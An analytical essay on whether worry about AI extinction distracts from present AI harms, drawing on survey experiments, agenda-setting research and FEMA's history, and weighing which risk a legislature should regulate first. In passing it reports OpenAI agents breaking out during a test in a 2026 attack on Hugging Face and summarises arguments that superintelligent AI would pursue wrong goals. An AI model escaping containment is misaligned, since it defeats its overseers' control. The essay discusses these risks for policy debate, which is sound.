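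Evidence could settle much of this dispute, but the two sides often look at different kinds of "attention", which can mean voters' worries, news coverage, the work of agencies or votes in a legislature. Concern about one risk may reduce one kind of attention to the other risk without affecting the rest.

### From a researchers' complaint to a public argument

The concern that misguided fears about AI may divert resources in unproductive directions predates ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo for this concern. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make artificial general intelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

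The argument spread in 2023, after leading researchers and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risks, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

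Nick Clegg took a similar view when he was president of global affairs at Meta. He wanted full attention on current problems and was sceptical of "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" (cited in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). His view counts against the critics' claim that talk of extinction serves the technology companies, since he was a senior executive at one of the largest.

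### Two premises and four effects

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, turn such statements into an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk about existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
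- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because its success both attracted investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. They add that the extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Their argument seems right, though ChatGPT's role doesn't rule out the possibility that the warnings also influenced investors.

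On the second effect, they point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Their influence came from money and position, so AI executives would probably be influential whatever they talked about. The critics got a better example in 2026, when President Trump and six company heads signed an accord that left safety mostly to the companies, within weeks of Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. But the same alarm increased pressure for compulsory testing, which suits the companies less.

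Swoboda and colleagues offer weak evidence against the third effect. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. They infer that companies worry about present damage to their brands and would rather restrict discussion of every risk. Two examples can't show what companies usually do, and a company could silence its staff and still prefer to discuss the distant future in public.

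On legislation, they cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job loss, and California, whose governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also say political leaders haven't been waiting for AI to reach some future capability before imposing burdens on companies. But the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 came close to that, because they covered only future models. The critics are therefore right about one prominent agreement, but it wasn't legislation, and their claim is wrong for most bills.

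The second premise assumes that attention to one risk must come at the expense of the other. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but accept some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about today's systems may want developers to remove biased or abusive text from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may expect that to achieve little. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so at least one author has a stake in that conclusion. Their argument against the claim that warnings cause distraction also relies more on plausible alternatives than on measurement.

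### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk made people less concerned about immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice.

In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

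The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
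| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the result in the last row fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, that result narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

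Study 2's drop was close enough to statistical significance to deserve more weight than the word "insignificant" suggests. But Study 3 tested the same effect with more people and found a small rise instead. Based on its published P value, the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely. However, half of Study 2's participants were British and each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas Study 3's participants were all American and rated every statement. The experiments can't rule out that distraction happens in Britain, though there is no obvious reason it would happen only there.

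Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare a catastrophe with a biased decision.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is a more cautious claim than the article's title. The experiments measured people's answers just after they had read a few headlines, so the results can't show the effect of years of coverage.

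The experiments also didn't limit participants' total concern, so someone could give both risks a nine. A committee chair with one free afternoon can't hold full hearings on both. Lobbyists, party leaders and committee staff also influence the chair, and a survey of the public doesn't measure how they respond to warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

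### Did money and policy move in 2023?

Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald for evidence about institutions. In late 2023, he compared policy, online interest and funding before and after that spring's wave of warnings about extinction. If the warnings had reduced support for work on present harms, some sign of it should have appeared by autumn.

There was little sign that concern about existential risk drew attention or money away from AI's present harms. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell slightly and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose slightly, but most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The Ford Foundation gave the League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per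 year. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The main exception was the British summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions of risks dealt with catastrophic dangers.

Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so they may have decided on the August 2023 awards before anyone signed the extinction statement. ChatGPT had also increased interest in all areas of AI, so funding for work on bias could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings. Grunewald's figures make a collapse in support very unlikely, but they can't rule out slower growth.

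California and Congress both later passed new laws against present harms, so their records don't show a collapse in action either. But counting bills can't measure whether warnings about superintelligence distracted policymakers, because it doesn't show what governments would have done without those warnings.

### Worry can grow while attention moves

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with climate change. Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" predicts that concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm this, since more people then began to doubt that climate change was real or serious. Covid-19 was a harder test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within a few weeks.

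Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious during lockdown as before. On the fourth, their rating of how serious it was for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

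The survey couldn't isolate the pandemic's effect. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires also happened in those 14 months, and they might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. A third of the original respondents didn't answer the second survey. The questions were also about beliefs, and someone can believe that a threat is serious without worrying much about it.

But Evensen and colleagues also counted British tweets, and there the pandemic made a large difference. The share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months, a drop of more than half. Tweets mentioning "covid" made up 1.511%. Climate change therefore lost 0.081 percentage points, and even if all of that went to Covid-19, it would account for only about a twentieth of the new subject's share:

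0.081 ÷ 1.511 ≈ 0.05

The pandemic reduced climate change's share of the conversation by more than half, but nearly all of the pandemic's own share came from other topics. Warnings about superintelligence could likewise draw most of their new attention from topics such as sport or tax policy and still badly damage a small campaign against biased software. Or they might take no attention from that campaign at all.

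*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that when people became more worried about Covid-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. The researchers summarised this as "worry begets worry", but an unrelated source of anxiety, such as a bad month at work, might produce the same pattern, because anxious people may give higher answers to every question.

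Some evidence, however, suggests that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of tweets from 2019 to 2021 that found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change as Covid-19 cases rose. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and mentions findings that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. Tweets are a poor measure of private worry, since people may stop posting about something that still frightens them, but the armed-conflict findings are harder to dismiss.

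Worry may also depend on attention in the long run. In CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven says that even briefly drawing people's attention to an environmental risk can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A risk that people stop thinking about seems less important. If AI bias disappeared from the news for several years, people might eventually worry less about it, even though one set of headlines made no difference.

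### Competition in the news

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that an issue can gain attention only at the expense of others because the news has limited room. An American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding more material, but he saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues covered, and audiences still had the same number of hours in the day.

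Zhu described the competition with an equation. For one issue and one rival, it is:

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of people who call the issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name the rival issue. M and N are the numbers of news stories about the issue and its rival. All four values come from the previous period. b and c measure how easily news changes people's minds. The first part represents people who switch to the issue from its rival because of news coverage, and the second represents people who switch away from the issue.

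Suppose 10% of people name fraud by AI and 30% name unemployment, and b and c are both 0.01. If there are 20 stories about fraud and 5 about unemployment, fraud gains 6 points and loses 0.5:

0.01 × 20 × 30 − 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 5.5

Zhu tested the model with polls and news reports from June 1990 to April 1991 on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. As more people became concerned about the war, fewer were concerned about the deficit, and vice versa. War news shifted people's concern to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and deficit news shifted some of it back when the federal government shut down in October 1990. But stories about either issue made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about how both would affect the economy.

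Zhu counted four of the six relationships as fitting his theory, but only two of those four were statistically significant. He also measured competition in public concern, although his argument began with limited space in the news. Pollsters asked people for the single most important problem, so one issue could gain only if another lost. Zhu noted that people in other studies who could name as many problems as they liked gave only four or five on average. That supports the idea of a limit, but it leaves room for two AI risks at once.

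Later work has mostly supported the idea that issues compete for attention. CityU CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from the research centre that Zhu directs, describes a study of 60 years of American public opinion in which competition between issues was stronger than cooperation or coexistence. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied a single story, the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Over four months of tweets, blogs and online news, they found that attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another.

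The ferry is the closer comparison for AI. An editor with room for one AI story today must choose between one about a chatbot that harmed a child and one about a model that escaped its test. The choice is less strict if a single article covers both risks, as articles about rogue agents and cyberattacks often could. Zhu's recession result suggests that superintelligence warnings would help current concerns that reporters connect with them, such as job loss and hacking. Biased hiring software probably gains less, because a reporter writing about machines escaping control has little reason to mention it.

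### Terrorism and the hurricane agency

There is more direct evidence of crowding out within the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps Americans prepare for and recover from disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government reorganised much of its emergency planning around terrorism, and on 1 March 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed FEMA.

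The sociologist Kathleen Tierney observed in 2005 that the reorganisation had reduced the emphasis on preparing for natural and technological disasters. She wrote this before Hurricane Katrina, so she was not explaining a failure with hindsight. Perrow (2005) added in *Using Organizations* that this had happened before. FEMA took on counter-terrorism work under Ronald Reagan, and its response to natural disasters suffered. Bill Clinton's administration repaired the damage, but counter-terrorism then consumed the agency's natural-disaster budget and skills again.

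Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the slow federal response became a national scandal. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, concluded that the emphasis on terrorism had "significantly degraded" the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. Birkland and Waterman, in *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*, linked some of the failures to how the country divides responsibility between the federal and state governments, but also to homeland security and the reduced attention to natural hazards that came with it.

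A wider study found much less disruption. May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption*, examined how the threat of terrorism affected several areas of policy on public risks over 25 years. The threat disrupted some areas and left others largely alone. Even where terrorism gained policymakers' attention, it didn't always lead to more policymaking. Creating a huge new department also changed federal agencies' involvement less than May and his colleagues had expected. They attribute the limited disruption to the established networks of specialists in each area, which protected their own work from the upheaval.

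Both accounts can be right if displacement depends on how leaders assign a new task. FEMA had to take on terrorism with the same budget and managers it used for hurricanes. According to a Hoover Institution article on FEMA's history, the agency lacks the resources to take on too many tasks at once. Specialists elsewhere kept separate budgets, so a new task was less likely to displace their work.

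Work on one AI risk is therefore most likely to displace work on the other when a government gives frontier testing to a team that already works on present harms, or the reverse, without hiring more people. The British institute that dropped bias when it turned towards security is a possible example, although politics probably influenced that choice more than staffing did. An employment regulator with its own investigators is safer, because new interest in superintelligence elsewhere in government won't necessarily take any of them away.

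### Can the two concerns help each other?

The two AI concerns may grow together, because people who learn of a new way a machine could hurt them don't usually become calmer about the old ways. Concern about immediate harm rose slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, which fits this idea. The pandemic research fits it too, since Covid-19 didn't reduce worry about climate change.

Campaigners can also help each other without meaning to. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the feared distraction had occurred neither in individual opinions nor in the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, people concerned about safety and people concerned about ethics had benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were mostly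 unwilling to work together.

Concern about one risk could plausibly help action on the other in an executive order, which can cover many subjects without a vote on each one. This is less reliable in a legislature, where combining the two issues can make both harder to pass. Utah's combined bill on child safety and frontier models drew on concern about a teenager's suicide, but its child protections stalled along with its frontier rules.

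The evidence that concern about one AI risk increases concern about the other is also modest. The rise in Study 1 was 0.18 on a five-point scale, and the smaller rise in Study 3 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It's safer to say that warnings about superintelligence leave concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

### Do near-term harms displace superintelligence risk?

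People who fear superintelligence sometimes make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention away from their issue. The headline experiments don't settle this. One group read only about immediate harms, but the article's regression results cover only the effect of the existential headlines. The effect could differ in the other direction. Someone who learns that AI might cause extinction may still worry about scams, while someone who thinks scams are the main problem may feel that a law against scams has dealt with AI.

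The two concerns can also damage each other by association, even when nobody is short of time or staff. Some politicians who disliked work on AI bias became suspicious of anything described as AI "safety", including efforts to prevent a catastrophe. The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute fits this account.

If displacement does come from scarce time, superintelligence risk is more likely to lose out in a legislature, because bills on present harms usually have clearer victims and more supporters. Drama helps a subject get headlines and attention at summits, where a host can choose the topic, but it matters less to a party leader who needs 60 votes. People who make the distraction argument tend to assume instead that the more dramatic subject wins.

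Neither Congress nor California offers a clear case of concern about present harms reducing action on superintelligence risk. Speaker Mike Johnson and Governor Gavin Newsom both accepted measures against present harms while opposing strict rules for frontier AI, but each had other reasons for his opposition.

### Where crowding out is likely

The distraction argument has the least support when applied to public worry. People seem able to take on a new fear without giving up their older ones, at least for a while. News space is more limited, and research on competing issues gives good reason to expect some crowding out there, but it doesn't show that coverage of superintelligence has been displacing coverage of present harms.

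The best historical case of crowding out is in agency effort, where FEMA's staff and budget had to cover both terrorism and hurricanes. Similar crowding out is likely in an AI agency under the same conditions. Bills certainly compete for floor time when the calendar is full, but none of the congressional measures from 2023 to 2026 clearly lost its place to a bill on the other AI risk. The international AI summits are a better example of competition for time because their agendas are short.

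Whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to the other depends on where the extra attention comes from. Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings a month, including two on AI, both about present harms. After a frightening incident, it holds two on superintelligence. If these replace hearings on farming and transport, present harms still get two hearings, although their share of the AI hearings falls from all to half. If leaders limit AI to two hearings, present harms may lose both. Measuring shares would show distraction in both cases, while counting hearings would show it only in the second.

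Much of the competition between the two risks probably happens before hearings, when a senator's only technology adviser decides which draft to work on that week. Hearings are public, but congressional offices don't publish how their staff divide their time.

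## If only one can be dealt with now, which should come first?

Legislative staff with a week to draft one AI bill must choose which risk it will address before researchers settle whether concern about one risk reduces action on the other. People who would start with near-term harms mostly stress how certain those harms are, while people who would start with superintelligence risk stress how much humanity could lose. Some of the arguments on each side are much better than others.

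### The case for near-term harms

The simplest argument for putting present harms first is that AI systems are already hurting people, and officials can test a remedy by counting complaints before and after it, then correct the rule. Neither is true of superintelligence, so a government that can deal with only one problem should choose the one where it can tell whether it is helping. Opponents of California's SB 1047 argued along these lines in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a letter to Governor Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

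But a government that waits for evidence of a catastrophe may get it too late to act. The premise about remedies is also too strong. A remedy can fail even when the harm is certain, as when a judge struck down two of California's three laws on deceptive election material. And anyone can check the results of some frontier rules, such as whether a duty to report incidents brings in reports.

Brookings argued in 2025 for spending scarce resources on more urgent AI harms, on the premise that there was "still plenty of time" to work on controlling superintelligence. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

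The premise that there is plenty of time is weaker now. The survey question was whether current methods would be enough, not how soon researchers might find better ones, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in autumn 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. He may be wrong, but the Brookings conclusion requires confidence that there is plenty of time, and doubting his forecast doesn't give a legislator that confidence. Brookings also accepted that safeguards would become necessary as systems approached general intelligence, so by its own reasoning the order should eventually change.

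Other critics argue that putting superintelligence first benefits AI companies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, observe that a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten any company's current business, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules against present harms cost companies money straight away. On this view, officials should start by holding companies to account for existing systems. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards selling shares to the public, and so gained from making their models sound all-powerful.

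This reasoning confuses the risk with the rules against it. Extinction won't appear in next year's accounts, but a yearly audit or a delayed release will, which may be why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Bengio (2024), one of the most cited AI researchers, also describes powerful lobbies working against regulation. Narayanan, who shares many of the critics' doubts about superintelligence, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the warnings are sincere but wrong, as they write in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*

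Loi and colleagues also note that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI safety, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich then helped lead the Senate's 2023 AI forums. But most of the forums dealt with near-term harms, so the connection doesn't seem to have shifted the agenda toward superintelligence risk. Industry influence is a good reason to stop companies from writing the rules, whichever risk policymakers address first.

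The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case for dealing with present harms first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, because organisations have to change how they work. Before a firm lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to work reliably on less important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. On this view, a catastrophic loss of control is the most speculative danger, and entrenched bias, job losses, inequality and damage to democracy matter far more.

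*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI isn't necessarily like earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a more concrete problem. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so customers' slow adoption of AI offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

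"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience against both attackers and runaway systems, meaning better defences for hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. Those defences would also protect people from catastrophes, so the paper's view supports putting near-term harms first less clearly than it seems to.

### The case for superintelligence risk

A government can repeal a bad rule on chatbots and compensate people denied loans by a biased program, but it can do nothing after human extinction. If it has to neglect one problem for a while, it should neglect the one whose damage it can repair later. This argument holds even if the chance of catastrophe is only modest.

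Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that the goals will very likely be wrong, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. They expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they think a forceful enough policy could prevent it. Suppose a reader gives each of the four claims about AI an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then:

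0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Assigning 50% to each claim gives a result of about 6%. A reader can doubt every claim and still conclude that the risk is large, provided somebody builds such a system.

Some present harms are as irreversible as extinction, such as the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Some remedies may also be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that controls on which models companies may release would permanently expand governments' power over research. But these losses are far smaller than extinction, so only someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would give them more weight.

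A separate argument is that superintelligence might arrive before a legislature gets another chance to act, whereas it can still regulate scams next session. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left, Common Dreams reports. Jacob Coxon told CNN that the danger could increase dramatically in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research themselves (Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

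Nobody can check a deadline like Hinton's in advance, and if he is right, a law that takes two years to write and enforce would come too late. Waiting to address near-term harms also hurts people, because someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam in 2027 won't get them back from a law passed in 2029.

Supporters of frontier rules can also point to gaps in the law. American courts and agencies can already punish fraud and discrimination whether or not the offender used AI, but no federal agency has a comparable power over a company that is losing control of its model. A new law would therefore add more if it addressed loss of control than if it addressed fraud or discrimination. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with the premise, noting that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated with or without AI.

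But existing law only helps victims who can use it, and many people rejected by a biased program never find out. It also does not cover every near-term harm. Congress had to write a new law in 2025 to deal with intimate deepfakes.

Segerie (2026), who runs the Paris AI safety centre CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that officials are worried about the wrong risks. In his view, most decision-makers are busy regulating bias and deepfakes while companies openly race towards superintelligence. He reports that of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". He adds that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda of the last G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration left out loss of control.

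Segerie acknowledges that he has a stake in this, since his organisation tries to persuade policymakers. His word counts show how rarely the submissions mention superintelligence, but they don't show that work on bias or deepfakes is the reason. His explanation is that most of the world's top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If he is right, they could have that conversation without dropping any bills on deepfakes.

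### What would one more vote achieve?

Most of these arguments compare whole problems, but a legislature can't solve a whole problem with a vote. It can hold one more hearing or pass one more law, so its staff should compare what each possible hearing or law would change.

Pandemics are an enormous problem, but how much further effort would achieve depends on the kind of effort. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Another panel would probably achieve little, while the first dollar of new funding might achieve a lot.

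The same comparison can help policymakers choose between two measures against superintelligence risk. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that some measures already popular with both parties could get 70 or more votes in the Senate. One candidate is a rule requiring companies to secure their models against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful ones. A ban on superintelligence addresses the danger more directly, but few members of Congress support it, so another hearing on it may change nothing.

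In an invented example, a legislature can pass one AI law now and the other in two years. The benefit of putting a law first is:

probability of the harm × size × share the law prevents × share of the benefit lost by waiting

| | Scam law | Frontier-model law |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm within ten years | 100% | 1% |
| Size, in units of harm | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share of the harm the law prevents | 20% | 1% |
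| Share of that benefit lost by waiting two years | 20% | 50% |
| Benefit of putting this law first | 400 | 500 |

Delaying the scam law by two years loses a fifth of its benefit, because it is then in force for only eight of the ten years. Delaying the frontier-model law loses half of its benefit, assuming the risk is greatest early on. The expected harm from the catastrophe (its probability multiplied by its size) is 100,000 units, ten times the 10,000 from scams. But the frontier-model law removes so little of that risk that the benefit of putting it first is only a quarter larger than the benefit of putting the scam law first.

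Changing a single number can reverse the order:

| Change | Scam law | Frontier-model law | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | Frontier models |
| Catastrophe has a 0.5% chance | 400 | 250 | Scams |
| Scams do twice as much harm | 800 | 500 | Scams |
| Scam law prevents 30% of the harm | 600 | 500 | Scams |
| Waiting costs the frontier-model law only 10% of its benefit | 400 | 100 | Scams |

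The example assumes that both laws pass. If the scam law has an 80% chance of passing and the frontier-model law has only a 20% chance, because the president might veto it, their expected benefits are 320 and 100. In Washington, the chance of passage may matter more than estimates of extinction risk.

Measuring stolen savings and deaths in the same "unit of harm" also requires a moral choice about how to weigh them, which the numbers don't show. People argue mostly about the probability of catastrophe, but nobody has good evidence for that probability or for the 1% share of the risk that the frontier-model law is assumed to prevent.

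### Can a disputed probability guide a legislature?

Real estimates of catastrophe aren't much better founded than the ones in the example. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton has suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote an April 2024 statement in which he put the risk above 50%.

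Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers can't guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model like those poker players can use. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

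Still, astronomers kept measuring rather than ignoring the 2% or treating it as a certainty. For AI, the equivalent is making companies report incidents and let outsiders test their models. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial that finds no expert consensus on extinction, also urges Congress to make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and to fund tests of high-risk models. A disputed probability can justify modest measures that help resolve the dispute, but it is a much weaker basis for a ban.

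A legislator also doesn't need an exact figure. In the example, the frontier-model law comes first if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.8%:

400 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.008

If every estimate she finds credible is above that, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect her choice. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle the matter, and she'll learn more by asking how a disaster would happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and suggests that the useful remedies are usually familiar. For example, a legislator worried about engineered pathogens can copy California's screening rule for synthetic genes without first settling on a probability of extinction.

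Restrictions on companies need a stronger justification than reports do. Narayanan and Kapoor require more justification for measures that address harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. The FRONTIER Act's audits are precautionary, but Congress would have to approve them. The concern about burdening people who aren't directly responsible applies more to misuse than to loss of control, because a developer is directly responsible if its own agents escape.

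Loi and colleagues object to comparing the risks by expected harm, because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by endless future generations, outweighs any present harm. But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths.

Their argument about rights is harder to answer with arithmetic, because they hold that a gain elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Whatever the calculation showed, a government would wrong people if it permanently refused to protect them from discrimination because extinction would be worse. Debating their bill second is a smaller wrong, as long as the legislature does get to it.

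### What the first law does to the second

The order may matter mainly because of the institutions the first law leaves in place. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* takes this view. It argues that there is a real possibility AI will bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also argues that governments will inevitably have to oversee these systems to some extent, which they can't do effectively without capable institutions. It therefore recommends that governments build that capacity early, while the form of the danger is still uncertain.

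Supporters of near-term action can use the same reasoning. According to Brookings, work on today's misbehaving models may offer clues to controlling later ones. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat, though they say this needs more research.

But some early laws close off later options. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautiously encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download, because this spreads power and helps defenders. They accept that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and a government can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. A failed bill can also use up goodwill. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the debate over California's SB 1047 united the bill's opponents, although California passed a lighter law on frontier AI a year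 later.

The Senate leader in the earlier example had ten favours to give. The children's bill cost five and the frontier bill eight, so she couldn't afford both. Suppose the children's bill also creates a testing office, which convinces three more senators that the government could supervise audits. The frontier bill then costs five:

5 + (8 − 3) = 10

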